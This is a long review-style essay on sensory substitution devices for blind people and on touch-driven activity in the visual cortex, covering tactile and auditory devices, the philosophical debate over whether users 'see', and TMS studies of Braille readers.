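Seven people blind from birth practised with about 25 objects, including a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. They could take 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by its fifth appearance they often needed less than ten seconds. They also became faster at identifying objects they had not met before. They could describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. People get little practice with partly hidden objects through ordinary touch, because a hand can reach round the object in front.

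The device was worse than a screen at some tasks. In one test, blind users judged which edge of a tilted checkerboard was further away. They were right 83 percent of the time and took 8.4 seconds on average, while sighted people who looked at the same 400 points on a monitor were right 97 percent of the time and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues blamed the slow answers mainly on the wheels that turned the camera, and argued that the coarse display limited users more than the skin did. The claim about the display is in some tension with their finding that switching off half the pins made surprisingly little difference to how well people detected small details inside an object.

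In the most famous episode, someone moved the zoom control on the lens while a well-trained user was in the chair, and the patch on his back suddenly expanded. The user "raised his arms and threw his head backward", according to Bach-y-Rita's description, quoted in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (O'Regan and Noë, 2001). The pins were behind him, so someone who felt only a spreading pressure would more likely have leaned forward. He reacted as if something were coming at him from the front, and too quickly to have reasoned it out. White and colleagues also describe users ducking when the image expanded.

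O'Regan and Noë take the reaction to show that locating objects with the device "truly resembles visual experience". The reaction is good evidence that the object seemed to be in front of him, but any sense that locates an object can prompt a quick reaction to it, as when people duck at the sound of a wasp near their ear.

The grid also had a flaw. The gap between its two middle columns was at least twice as wide as the others, so when a stripe moved steadily across the camera's picture, the buzzing had to cross the wider gap in the same time as the narrower ones. Nobody noticed a jump. White and colleagues compare this to the eye's blind spot, although here the camera picked up everything and only the spacing on the skin was irregular. Users apparently perceived the stripe's movement as it was in the camera's picture and ignored how far the buzzing had travelled across their backs.

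### Objects away from the body

Users often said they stopped noticing the pins and became aware of objects in front of them. Researchers call this distal attribution, meaning that the person attributes the stimulation to something at a distance instead of feeling it as contact with the skin.

The best-known description comes from Guarniero, a philosophy student who trained with the device and published an account in 1974, which Deroy and Auvray quote at length. Soon after he learned to scan with the camera, Guarniero writes, "the sensations no longer felt as if they were on my back", and he became less and less aware of the pins. By then, objects had a top and bottom and a left and right side.

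Guarniero adds that the objects had "no depth" and existed in an ordered, two-dimensional space, which is a problem for philosophers who use this passage as evidence that objects appeared out in space. At that stage, he had stopped feeling the objects on his back but did not yet perceive them as near or far. Other users did perceive distance, so this may have been a stage in learning. But a user can stop feeling objects on the skin without perceiving their distance, so a report of the first change isn't evidence of the second.

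Deroy and Auvray also point out that a philosophy student is not a naive subject, and that the evidence for distal attribution consists mostly of people's own reports. Later reports vary. O'Regan and Noë describe work by Lenay in which people wore a single light sensor on one finger and felt a vibration or heard a beep whenever it pointed at a lamp. They quickly said that they no longer noticed the signal and sensed an object in front of them, even when there was no signal. *The Unfolding Space Glove* (2022), which describes a device worn on the hand, found no clear signs of distal attribution in what users said after two hours, although they did connect the stimulation closely with places and movements. Early users of Bach-y-Rita's equipment usually had 20 to 40 hours of training, so two hours may have been too short.

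### Whether the user has to control the camera

White and colleagues noticed that people described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. They proposed, as a plausible hypothesis, that people attribute stimulation to a stable outside world if and only if its shifts correspond exactly to their own movements of the sensor. O'Regan and Noë treat the observation as confirming their sensorimotor theory.

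Controlling the camera helped people recognize shapes. When users had to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart with a fixed camera and no feedback, they were still close to chance after 60 trials. When the camera stayed fixed but the experimenters corrected their mistakes, they reached 60 percent after 54 trials. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they made no mistakes in the third block of 18 trials and answered within a second. Feedback therefore produced some learning even without movement.

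But movement isn't necessary for recognizing shapes. In a later test in the chair, experienced blind users judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal, and rarely moved the camera before answering. They and a group of sighted people looking at a monitor made one mistake between them in 480 trials. Ptito and colleagues used a computer to send four fixed shapes to the tongue (a square, a triangle, a rectangle and the letter E), so people had no camera to move and no other way to explore the image. Blind and blindfolded sighted people learned the task equally well in ten sessions of about 15 minutes.

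None of this refutes the claim about distal attribution, because people can recognize a square on the tongue while feeling it as a square on the tongue. Briscoe accepts that controlling the camera leads people to perceive objects at a distance, but he explains it differently. When something buzzes against your back, the most likely cause is usually an object touching your back. If the buzzing changes whenever you turn a camera, that cause becomes unlikely, which gives the perceptual system grounds for attributing the buzzing to something else. To locate objects relative to your body, the system also needs information about where the camera is pointing. People who move the camera themselves get this information from their muscles and joints and from their motor commands.

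On Briscoe's account, movement matters because it provides information, so another source of the same information should work as well. The calculation with the box, for example, requires the distance the camera has travelled, but it doesn't depend on whether the user walked or was pushed in a wheelchair.

He cites a 2010 experiment in which Siegle and Warren taught people to judge the distance of a lamp using a light sensor on one finger and a single motor on the back. The motor could only be on or off, so the pattern on the skin had no shape or size. People swept one arm back and forth, and could in principle triangulate the lamp's distance from the directions the finger pointed when the motor came on. Siegle and Warren concluded that the arm movements helped by revealing this information, and that people did not need to learn how their movements changed the stimulation. But the result doesn't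 decide between the two theories, because everyone who learned the task moved their own arm.

Briscoe's better evidence is indirect. In the 1950s and 1960s, Held and Hein gave people prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Those who moved their own hand while watching it adapted, and those whose hand an experimenter moved did not. This looked like strong support for the importance of active movement, but later experimenters found adaptation in people who were moved passively, and even in people who kept still, provided that the mismatch between the seen and felt positions of the hand was obvious enough. Something similar may be true of the tactile devices. To test this, an experimenter would have to move the camera for users while letting them feel where it was pointing. Briscoe discusses such a test only as a possibility in principle.

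If he is right, the shift from the skin to the outside world is a change in the cause to which the perceptual system attributes a sensation, and it could happen entirely within touch. On O'Regan and Noë's account, however, learning how the input changes with movement itself makes the experience more like seeing.

### How good the devices are now

Tongue displays are still in use. *Auditory and tactile frequency mapping for visual distance perception* (2025) lists one, BrainPort, among current aids, along with glasses that describe the surroundings aloud. Tongue displays do not give blind people anything close to ordinary sight.

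*Hippocampal Subfield Volumetry and Navigation in Congenital Blindness* (Chebat, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports how people who had never used a tongue display navigated a full-size obstacle course with a 100-electrode model. Everyone wore a blindfold and practised on four runs in one set of corridors before walking through another. Participants pointed at each obstacle they noticed, then tried to get past without touching it.

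| Group | Stage | Obstacles detected | Obstacles avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind from birth | training | 62% | 33% |
| Blind from birth | test | 72% | 54% |
| Sighted | training | 53% | 45% |
| Sighted | test | 69% | 60% |

Both groups clearly learned, and neither learned significantly more than the other. But even in the test, blind participants failed to avoid almost half the obstacles, which would be dangerous on a street. *Neural Networks Mediating Perceptual Learning in Congenital Blindness* (Chebat, Schneider and Ptito, 2020) had already reported these scores, and the 2026 analysis compares them with the volumes of parts of the hippocampus.

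According to the earlier paper, in training all participants could point accurately to obstacles and describe them as near or far. It also reports that everyone could "see" the objects, with the word in quotation marks. Pointing is evidence about where an object seems to be, but people can point just as accurately at a sound.

Deroy and Auvray doubt that better hardware will close the gap with sight. The skin can take in much less spatial detail at once than the eye, and they add that nobody has shown users of any of these devices identifying or following several objects at the same time. They also argue that users have to learn a translation code, and that this would limit them even if the display had many more points.

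### Sight, touch or something like reading

Briscoe lists five possible descriptions of what a trained user has: touch that reaches distant objects, a degree of sight, a new sense, mental images based on touch, or quick inferences from touch. The correct description may vary from person to person, since only some have visual memories to form images from.

O'Regan and Noë defend the second description. The size and position of the tactile image change with movement much as they do in vision, and on their theory these patterns of change make an experience visual. They accept that the device provides no colour, no stereoscopic depth and very little detail, so the experience will differ from normal vision. But they think that users of the device still see, just as people who are colour-blind or have only one eye do.

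Bach-y-Rita was more cautious and preferred to keep "see" in quotation marks, partly because users were disappointed to feel nothing when they examined pictures of people they loved. Their lack of emotion is poor evidence either way. O'Regan and Noë reply that emotional reactions may be linked to the sensations a person had when the attachments formed. Deroy and Auvray mention similar reports from people born blind who gained sight through cataract surgery and certainly do see.

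In "Spatial Perception via Tactile Sensation", his 2003 reply to Hurley and Noë, Ned Block argues that people use feelings on the skin to perceive how things are arranged in space, and that these feelings remain tactile. According to a note in Block's list of publications, the journal printed the title with its two halves reversed, which turned his thesis into a claim that nobody in the debate holds.

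Prinz (2006) makes the case for touch in more detail in *Putting the Brakes on Enactive Perception*. We can feel the shape of an object with the end of a cane, the surface of a road through a car and the distance of a fire by its heat. In each case we perceive something that isn't touching the skin, and nothing about the experience is visual. An experience also doesn't change its character just because it carries information that usually comes through another sense. When we hear a smoke alarm, we learn that there is smoke, but we don't smell it. Prinz guesses that the device lets people make automatic inferences from touch about where things are.

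The smoke alarm is the weaker example, because its sound doesn't vary with the shape of the smoke or with most of what the listener does. O'Regan and Noë could say that it lacks the patterns of change their theory requires. The cane is harder for them to dismiss. They discuss a similar case from William James, in which a person writing with a pen feels the roughness of the paper at the tip of the pen and not at the fingers. They use it to show that where we feel a sensation depends on how it changes with movement. But the writer is plainly still feeling the paper. Sensations can move away from the skin without becoming visual, so Guarniero's report and the flinch from the zoom lens both fit Block's description.

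Prinz would also put little trust in someone blind from birth who reported visual experiences with the device, since that person could not recognize them as visual. Someone who went blind later could recognize them, but might be adding visual images from memory. This is a serious obstacle to proving that the experience is visual. But someone blind from birth knows what touch is like, and could still say whether the experience is different from touch. When Ptito and colleagues questioned their blind participants afterwards, none reported visual imagery. That isn't strong evidence against O'Regan and Noë, whose theory would not predict much visual experience from fixed shapes that the user could not explore.

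Deroy and Auvray think both sides mistakenly treat using the device as exercising a single sense. They compare it to reading. Children can learn to get words from marks on a page because they already understand speech and can connect the marks with sounds and meanings they know. Similarly, someone who learns to recognize a right angle with a substitution device already knows what a right angle is, and learns to judge that a certain pattern of stimulation indicates one. With practice, the judgement becomes fast and automatic.

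This account fits the evidence that instruction matters. In the chair, some people learned to identify three shapes perfectly in as little as ten minutes when the experimenters presented the shapes in pairs and said which was which. Deroy and Auvray also cite a study of a device that turns images into sounds. Its users recognized new objects faster when the objects belonged to a category from their training, as they would if general knowledge were guiding them.

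The comparison with reading is less convincing for touch. The shapes of letters have no natural connection with the sounds of words, but a square object produces a square patch on the skin, and people can already recognize shapes by touch. Deroy and Auvray acknowledge this and say their analogy suits image-to-sound devices better. A complete beginner in the chair also correctly described a hollow tetrahedron, including the shape of the space inside it, and can hardly have been relying on a code learned through long practice.

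Much of the argument depends on whether trained users can still feel the stimulation on their skin. O'Regan and Noë accept that they can, for example if it hurts or itches. This rules out the idea that a visual experience simply replaces the tactile one. Block and Prinz would expect this, and it also fits the comparison with reading, since a fluent reader can still attend to the ink. Defenders of quasi-vision can reply that the user has two experiences at once, just as someone can look at a tree while feeling an itch in one eye. Kiverstein and Farina take a position of this kind in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, holding that all users have tactile sensations but that what trained users perceive is "not merely tactile".

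The itch is an imperfect comparison, because it has nothing to do with the shape of the tree, whereas the buzzing on the skin has the shape of the object. It would therefore help to ask users, while they attend to the buzzing, whether they are aware of the object's shape in any other way. Suppose the object is square. If users find only a buzzing square and a sense that its cause is two metres away, they are perceiving space by touch. If they are also aware of a square that doesn't seem to buzz, Block's description leaves something out. O'Regan and Noë report that users move easily from a display on the back to one on the forehead, so the skill isn't tied to one patch of skin. That doesn't show whether users perceive the shape only by touch, since people can also recognize a letter by touch whether someone traces it on their palm or on their back.

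Functionalists can expect the tactile feeling to persist, because the device gives stimulation of the skin a new role without removing the old one. The user may still turn down a strong current on the tongue, and still wants to scratch an itch under the pins. Identity theorists should also expect the feeling to persist, because the cortex for touch continues to receive signals from the skin. The two theories would make different predictions only if the stimulation stopped playing its usual role in touch altogether, which a device that works through healthy skin can't easily bring about.

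## Touch in the visual cortex of blind people

The visual cortex of someone who has been blind since early childhood no longer gets input from the eyes and responds to touch instead. In people who use the tactile devices, by contrast, the cortex for touch still gets its usual input. The visual cortex of early-blind people is therefore a human counterpart to that of the rewired ferrets, with no surgery and with participants who can describe what they feel. Activity there is a case of deference if it feels like touch, and of dominance if it still produces an experience of light.

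Brain scans can't show which of these happens. An area may be active during a task without helping with it, or may help without producing any sensation of its own, so researchers have had to test separately whether the area helps and whether it produces sensation.

### Braille readers in the scanner

A Braille character consists of raised dots in up to six positions, arranged in two columns of three, which allows 63 combinations. The reader moves a fingertip along the line and has to feel the dots, recognize the pattern and understand the word. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and his colleagues found that blind people use the visual cortex to read Braille, as well as the cortex for touch. *How the Blind "See" Braille* (Sadato, 2005) reviews this experiment and those that followed.

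The group used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer. Active brain tissue draws more blood, so comparing scans taken during a task and at rest shows where activity has changed. In Braille readers who had lost their sight early in life, primary and secondary visual areas became more active when they had to tell patterns apart by touch. The same areas became less active in sighted people doing tactile tasks. Touch that required no judgement did not activate the visual cortex in either group. The blind readers' visual cortex therefore seemed to be involved in working out what the finger was touching.

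In a follow-up, Sadato (1998) scanned eight blind people who were proficient Braille readers while they decided whether strings of eight Braille letters were words. Sighted people can't do this task, so ten sighted people and six other blind people did touch tasks that didn't involve Braille. Blind people showed less activity than sighted people in a secondary area for touch, and more in the lower part of the visual cortex, which sighted people use to recognize shapes by eye.

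The age at which someone loses their sight affects which visual areas respond to touch. Sadato's group compared people who had gone blind before and after age 16. Telling patterns apart by touch activated the later visual areas in both groups, but it activated the primary visual cortex only in those who had gone blind earlier. Late-blind people who had never learned Braille also showed activity in the later areas, so this change seems to come from losing sight rather than from years of reading with the fingers. Studies are hard to compare, however, because researchers define early blindness differently. Voss (2013), in *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, notes that the term usually means blindness before about age five, but that some studies include people who lost their sight as late as 14.

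Picturing the letters is unlikely to explain the activity in readers blind from birth, who have no visual memories to draw on. When Ptito and colleagues trained people to recognize shapes on the tongue, only the blind participants, who reported no visual imagery, showed a significant response in the visual cortex. Imagery is harder to rule out in someone who could see until the age of ten.

Sadato also infers that touch signals reach the visual cortex from other parts of the cortex. Touch signals from one hand go to the opposite side of the thalamus, and the visual part of the thalamus supplies only the cortex on its own side. If the signals crossed into the visual pathway within the thalamus, touching something with the right hand should activate only the left visual cortex, but it activates both sides. The signals probably enter through the later visual areas, since those areas respond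 to touch in both early-blind and late-blind people. On this account, touch signals reach the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eye first enter the cortex, near the end of their route.

### Errors after a pulse or a stroke

In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether blind readers need this activity. They used repetitive TMS, which delivers rapid trains of pulses, to disrupt different parts of the cortex while early-blind people identified Braille or embossed Roman letters by touch. Pulses over the visual cortex caused errors in both tasks. Some readers said that dots were missing or that they felt extra ones. The same kind of stimulation did not increase sighted people's errors in identifying embossed letters by touch, although it does disrupt their vision.

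Cohen's group repeated the experiment in 1999 with people who had gone blind after about the age of 14. Pulses over the visual cortex did not increase their errors. This fits Sadato's finding that touch activates the primary visual cortex only in people who lost their sight early.

Another laboratory got the same main result. Kupers, Pappens and colleagues (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, found that blind people made significantly more reading errors after repetitive TMS over the visual cortex and no longer got faster when they reread the same list of words. Repetitive TMS over the primary cortex for touch had neither effect.

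That last result is hard to take at face value. Sadato points out that people who lose the primary cortex for touch can no longer tell things apart by touch, so Braille readers must need it. The pulses may have missed the part that serves the reading finger, or the disruption may have worn off before the reading test. The lack of an effect from TMS over an area is weak evidence that the area does nothing.

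In 2000 Roy Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind since early in life and an expert Braille reader, who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. Voss calls this perhaps the most striking evidence that the visual cortex has a use in blind people. He also describes a middle-aged blind person who had trouble reading Braille while having visual hallucinations and read normally again once they ended. One explanation is that the hallucinations occupied cortex that the reader needed for Braille, though an illness that causes hallucinations could interfere with reading in other ways.

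None of this shows that activity in the visual cortex feels like anything. Brain damage can leave sighted people unable to read letters they still see clearly, and a Braille reader might similarly feel all the dots but no longer recognize them. The visual cortex of blind people also takes part in language. Amedi, Floel and colleagues (2004), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the occipital pole interferes with verbal processing*, found that magnetic pulses there disrupted a task in which blind people came up with verbs, which involves no touch. Some of the errors in Braille could therefore come from trouble with words. The errors with repeated lists in the 2007 experiment fit this explanation particularly well.

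The missing and extra dots are better evidence of a changed sensation, because the readers were describing how the letters felt. But someone who fails to recognize a letter may conclude that a dot was missing. To test for this, an experimenter could use a single dot in place of a letter and ask only whether it was there. If pulses over the visual cortex made people miss dots or feel dots that weren't there, difficulty recognizing letters could not explain the errors.

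### An active area that a reader did not need

A more recent experiment shows why imaging needs this kind of check. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *In a case of longstanding low vision regions of visual cortex*, studied S, a 60-year-old man who had lost most of his sight from about the age of six. He can still read greatly magnified print at 40 to 100 words per minute, and he reads Braille at 110. In a scanner, the part of his visual cortex that serves the centre of gaze responded more to Braille letters under his finger than to visual patterns, while the parts that serve the edges of the visual field responded more to vision. Earlier researchers had interpreted this as an efficient division of labour, with touch taking over the cortex that S no longer needed for his remaining sight.

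Silson and colleagues tested this by delivering four rapid pulses while S felt one of four Braille letters and said which it was. He made about one extra error in 30 trials when the pulses were over the touch-responsive part of his visual cortex, and about 13 when they were over the cortex for touch. The three sighted people in the comparison group showed a similar pattern, although their visual cortex had not responded to touch in the scanner.

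So an area can respond strongly to Braille without contributing much to telling Braille letters apart. Silson and colleagues suggest that S's visual cortex receives touch signals through connections that everyone has, which normal vision suppresses. The result doesn't contradict Cohen's, because S still has some sight and was not born blind. It is also a negative result, so the experiment may have missed a real effect. Bola, Szwed and Marchewka (2019) had found that, in sighted people who had learned some Braille, pulses over the early visual cortex about 120 to 220 milliseconds after the touch interfered with recognizing letters. The pulses in S's experiment came at 0, 50, 100 and 150 milliseconds, so only the last one or two may have come at the right time. S's task, identifying one of four letters, was also much simpler than reading a sentence.

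Bola's participants could see, so their result also raises the question of how new the visual cortex's role in touch is in blind people. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that several visual areas in sighted adults became more responsive to Braille after a reading course. In a 1999 experiment, pulses over the visual cortex made sighted people worse at judging the orientation of ridges under a finger. The visual cortex may therefore contribute a little to touch in everyone and much more in blind people. But the pulses gave the sighted people no sensation of touch, so their visual cortex was helping them judge what they felt without producing a tactile feeling when stimulated. Experiments on Braille errors can't rule out that the same is true in blind people.

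### A tingle on the tongue

Researchers can get evidence about experience by stimulating the visual cortex when nothing is touching the skin and asking people what they feel. Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, did this with people blind from birth and with blindfolded sighted people, before and after a week of training with the tongue display.

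Before the training, the sighted people saw phosphenes and the blind people did not. Afterwards, blind participants reported brief, distinct tingling on the tongue when a pulse reached the visual cortex. Its strength, extent and position on the tongue depended on where the experimenters held the coil. The sighted participants had learned the tasks equally well, but none felt anything on the tongue.

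The group had separately used PET to measure how much of the visual cortex each blind participant activated while using the tongue display. The larger this area was, the more sites produced a tingle when pulsed. This is what one would expect if the pulses were acting on tissue that the training had brought into use for the tongue.

The group then reasoned that Braille readers, who had far more than a week's practice, should feel pulses to the visual cortex in their fingers. The second study, published in 2008 with Maurice Ptito as first author, applied single pulses across the entire visual cortex. Some blind readers felt touches in their fingers, and pulses at different places produced feelings in different fingers. Blindfolded sighted people who knew no Braille reported only phosphenes. The number of places that produced a finger sensation seemed to increase with hours of daily reading,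 speed and dexterity, and the person with the most sensations was the best reader.

| Participants | Relevant practice | Reports when pulses reached the visual cortex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blind from birth | none with the tongue display | no phosphenes |
| Blind from birth | a week with the tongue display | tingling on the tongue |
| Sighted | a week with the tongue display | phosphenes, nothing on the tongue |
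| Early blind | years of Braille | touches in the fingers, in some participants |
| Sighted | no Braille | phosphenes only |

In a later review, *The nature of consciousness in the visually deprived brain*, Kupers, Pietrini and colleagues (2011) present the two studies as the first direct demonstration that activity in a remapped visual cortex feels "tactile, not visual". They conclude that the source of the input, rather than the area of cortex, determines what the experience is like. This is deference, and the evidence for it differs in kind from the ferrets' choice of a spout, because the participants reported where they felt a sensation instead of classifying a light.

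A week of training is too short for long new connections to grow across the brain, so Kupers and colleagues think the training strengthened existing connections between the visual cortex and the parietal cortex, which includes the areas for touch. Anatomists have found connections from parietal areas to the early visual areas in monkeys with normal sight. In sighted people, according to Kupers and colleagues, the much stronger input from the eyes masks these connections. This would explain why the same training gave the sighted participants no tingling.

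The second study makes the first seem puzzling. If years of Braille reading are enough for a pulse to the visual cortex to produce a feeling in the finger, then any practised Braille readers in the first study should have felt something in their fingers before they used the tongue display. The 2011 review mentions only that the blind participants had no phosphenes in the session before training. Perhaps few of them read much Braille, or perhaps nobody noticed a faint sensation until the training taught them to attend to one.

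### Which part of the brain produces the feeling

The connections that Kupers and colleagues rely on also create the biggest problem for their conclusion. Excitation from a pulse may spread along them to the part of the touch cortex that normally serves the tongue, which then produces a feeling of touch as it always has. If so, the visual cortex only passes on the signal, and the experience matches the tissue that produced it, which is consistent with identity theory.

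The coil's electric field is unlikely to have reached the cortex for touch directly. The areas for the tongue and fingers are several centimetres away, and the field would also have reached them in the sighted participants, who felt nothing in the tongue or fingers. Spread along nerve fibres is much harder to exclude. It should be greatest in people whose visual and tactile areas have strong working connections, who are also the people in whom Kupers and colleagues expect deference. On either explanation, tingling would increase with training, Braille reading and the size of the active area on the PET scan. Spread along fibres would also produce the orderly relation between places on the visual cortex and particular fingers if each place had connections to a different part of the cortex for touch.

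Phosphenes show that the character of a sensation is a poor guide to where the coil was. *Characterization of Visual Percepts Evoked by Noninvasive Stimulation* describes phosphenes that people saw when researchers stimulated the posterior parietal cortex, well in front of the primary visual area. This alone doesn't show that the experience of light arises under the coil, because the pulse may have excited the visual areas through their connections with the parietal cortex. Pulses over the visual cortex of blind people may likewise excite the parietal cortex through these connections.

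An experimenter could test this by using repetitive TMS to quiet the tongue area of the touch cortex, then delivering single pulses to the visual cortex. If the tingling stayed the same, the visual cortex would not be relying on the tongue area. It would be harder to interpret the result if the tingling disappeared, because feeling a touch may normally require several areas to exchange signals. The visual cortex could then be part of the system for touch in blind people and still produce no sensation by itself.

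This second possibility matters because functionalists don't need the visual cortex to produce a feeling on its own. If a blind reader's visual cortex takes in signals about the finger and sends its results to areas that deal with touch, it has a tactile role, and functionalists should expect stimulating it to produce a tactile experience. The spread of signals along nerve fibres would be part of how it carries out that role. But then the experiments would not show that the visual cortex can replace the cortex for touch, because both would be involved.

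### How far to trust the reports

Suggestion can influence people's reports of faint sensations. Hoeft, Wu and colleagues (2008), in *Electronically Switchable Sham Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation (TMS) System*, call bias and placebo effects clear concerns with TMS because the coil clicks and makes muscles twitch. Blind participants in the tongue study had just spent a week paying close attention to tingling on the tongue, so a click and a tap at the back of the head might have been enough to make them notice and report an ordinary feeling in the mouth.

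The sighted participants are a partial control for suggestion, since they had the same training and presumably similar expectations. But they also saw phosphenes, which gave them something obvious to report, while the blind participants saw none and may have searched harder for some other sensation. The differences between places on the cortex are stronger evidence against suggestion. Suggestion would have to be very consistent to make someone feel one finger with the coil in one position and a different finger with the coil two centimetres away, especially if participants gave the same answers when the experimenters returned to the same positions in a random order.

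The parietal experiment included good checks for whether people reported phosphenes when they shouldn't. On some trials, the researchers turned the coil on its edge, so that it clicked and tapped the scalp without inducing much current in the brain. On others, they delivered real pulses to places that did not normally produce phosphenes. They mixed both kinds of trial in at random. Hoeft and colleagues built an attachment that switches between real and fake pulses from one trial to the next, so that neither the participant nor the experimenter knows which is coming. A study of blind people's tactile sensations would be much more convincing if it used all of these checks.

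Both studies also had few participants, and in the second only some of the blind readers felt anything in their fingers. The 2011 review says only that blind participants reported finger sensations, which makes the effect sound more general than it was. With so few people, one or two of them could easily account for much of the relation between reading skill and the number of sensations. The readers who felt nothing may have had a visual cortex that was hard to excite with a single pulse, or they may have used it for Braille in a way that involved no sensation.

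The experiments on reading errors have support from more than one group and from the effects of a stroke. The evidence about experience is narrower, because Kupers, Ptito and several of the same colleagues carried out both studies. S's case isn't direct evidence about experience, since Silson and colleagues measured whether S could tell letters apart, not what he felt when a pulse reached his visual cortex. There is therefore much stronger evidence that early-blind people use their visual cortex to read Braille than that activity there feels like touch.

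Even if every report is accurate, these participants provide only limited evidence about deference. People blind from birth have never had a phosphene, so their visual cortex may never have been able to produce an experience of light. If so, the new input did not replace a visual quality with a tactile one, and the only contrast is with what the same area does in other people. The ferrets had the same limitation, because their auditory cortex had never processed sound. Someone who has seen, lost their sight and then learned to rely on touch would be a better test, though touch affects the visual cortex less in people who go blind late. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training* describes some blind people who report flashes of light when something touches them, so touch signals that reach the visual cortex sometimes produce more than a feeling of touch.

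## Blind people who report seeing when they are touched or hear sounds

Some people who have lost their sight say they see light when something touches them or they hear a sound. If the touch or sound activates their visual cortex, these are cases of dominance, because the area still produces an experience of light despite its new input.

### Three months of lines on the palm

In *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* (2011), Ortiz, Poch and colleagues trained 18 blind people and 10 blindfolded sighted people to recognize lines by touch. A grid of 1,536 nylon pins touched the palm of one hand. Every second, some of the pins vibrated for 300 milliseconds to form a vertical, horizontal or oblique line. Participants trained for an hour a day, five days a week, for three months, so each person felt roughly 200,000 lines.

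Everyone improved. At the start, the blind participants missed 15 percent of the lines and misjudged the orientation of another 7 percent. By the end, both figures were below 1 percent.

During the last three weeks, seven of the blind participants reported seeing flashes of light. The flashes lengthened into lines, which almost always had the same orientation as the line on the palm. They also grew more vivid, and for four of the seven the feeling of touch faded. A 14-year-old boy said, "I see it but I do no longer feel it in my hand." The other 11 blind participants denied seeing anything when the experimenters asked, and none of the sighted participants reported any lights.

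The experimenters recorded electrical activity from the scalp before and after the training and estimated where in the brain it came from. After training, the visual cortex became the main site of activity in the seven blind participants who saw lights, but showed no such response in the other 11 blind participants. The sighted participants' strongest activity after training was also in areas that included the visual cortex, yet they saw no lights. A response to touch in the visual cortex is therefore not enough to produce an experience of light, at least at the level of detail that 32 scalp electrodes can measure.

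The lights don't seem to have helped with the task. The seven people who saw them responded about 29 milliseconds faster after training, and the other blind participants about 46 milliseconds faster, though neither change was statistically significant. After training, everyone could identify the orientation of the lines by touch almost perfectly. The lights may have matched the lines only because the participants already knew from touch which line was being presented.

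The training was passive. Participants had to keep the hand still while a computer generated the lines, so they had no camera to aim and no object to explore. This is a problem for O'Regan and Noë's sensorimotor theory, because it gives no reason to expect that lines on the palm would come to look like anything when they did not change with the participants' movements.

### Who saw the lights

The age at which the participants had lost their sight made a large difference:

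| Age at blindness | Participants | Still perceived some light | Saw lights when touched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From birth | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 12 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 16 to 45 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the seven who saw lights could still perceive a little light with their eyes. Light in the room can't explain what they reported, because it would not have matched the orientation of the pins. Still, a visual cortex that receives even weak signals from the eyes may keep abilities it would otherwise lose. The other three had no sight left, but they had lost it at ages 9, 12 and 35. All seven could recognize light because they either remembered it or could still see some.

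Ortiz and colleagues suggest that the effect requires some earlier stimulation of the visual pathway, but not too much. Age at blindness could matter because the visual cortex may need a period of sight before activity there can produce an experience of light, which would exclude people blind from birth. It could also matter because touch signals must activate the visual cortex, and they do so more readily in people who go blind early. People who go blind in childhood are the most likely to meet both conditions.

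The training was a better test of the second condition than of the first. The four people blind from birth saw no lights, but their visual cortex also didn't respond to touch, so we can't tell from their results what such a response would have felt like. Ptito and colleagues did find activity in the visual cortex of people blind from birth after training with the tongue display, and Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not fully agree with earlier research.

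The groups in the table are also so small that the pattern would be much weaker if two or three people had reported something different. After hearing the blind participants' reports, Ortiz and colleagues divided them into those who saw lights and those who did not, and it's easier to find a pattern in age when the results are already known. The participants also differed in other ways, including the cause of their blindness and their present age. The three youngest, aged 14 to 16, all saw lights, but so did the two oldest, aged 69 and 72.

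### Pictures made of sound

The vOICe is a sensory substitution device that turns camera images into sound. It scans each image from left to right, usually about once a second. A point's height in the image sets the pitch of its tone, and its brightness sets the loudness. The sound moves from the left ear to the right during the scan. A bright line that slopes upwards to the right produces a rising tone, a horizontal line produces a steady one, and a vertical line produces a short burst of many pitches at once.

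*An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (Meijer, 1992) describes the original version, which could handle images of up to 64 by 64 points in 16 shades of grey. Meijer reconstructed images from the sounds by computer to show that the sounds preserved the visual information. He left for later tests whether listeners could extract that information, and recommended testing people blind from birth separately from those who had lost their sight later.

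Ward and Meijer (2010), in *Visual experiences in the blind induced by an auditory sensory substitution device*, described two blind users of such a device who reported detailed visual experiences. These began within months of immersive use and continued to develop for years. Sounds could also trigger them when the users were not wearing the device. Ward and Meijer suggest that this may be acquired synaesthesia, in which stimulating one sense comes to produce an additional experience in another. They think the experiences probably depended on what the users remembered from when they could see, such as shapes and perspective.

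Pat Fletcher, one of the first users of The vOICe, lost her sight in an industrial accident almost 20 years before she tried the device. *Artificial Synesthesia for Synthetic Vision*, a page on the developer's website, includes several of her accounts. After some months of use, she turned back to her kitchen sink and was stunned to see it in depth. She later compared what she saw to a black-and-white television show, with clear white light that shaded down to black. Without the device, she saw only a grey fog through a small part of her left eye.

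Her accounts also suggest that memory contributed a good deal. When she stood in the doorways of her own rooms, which she already knew by touch, she sensed their depth "with my mind filling in the rest of the picture". To find out how much of the picture came from the sound, an experimenter would have to move the furniture without telling her and ask what she saw. An accurate description of the new arrangement would show that the sound supplied the layout, though memory might still supply the visual appearance.

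### Lights that nobody trained for

Some people who lose their sight as adults develop such experiences without any device or training. One man had retinitis pigmentosa, a disease that gradually destroys the retina, and was completely blind by 40. Two years later, touches on his hand began to produce vivid visual impressions of movement, expansion or jumping. The impressions were stronger when he held the hand in front of his face than behind his head.

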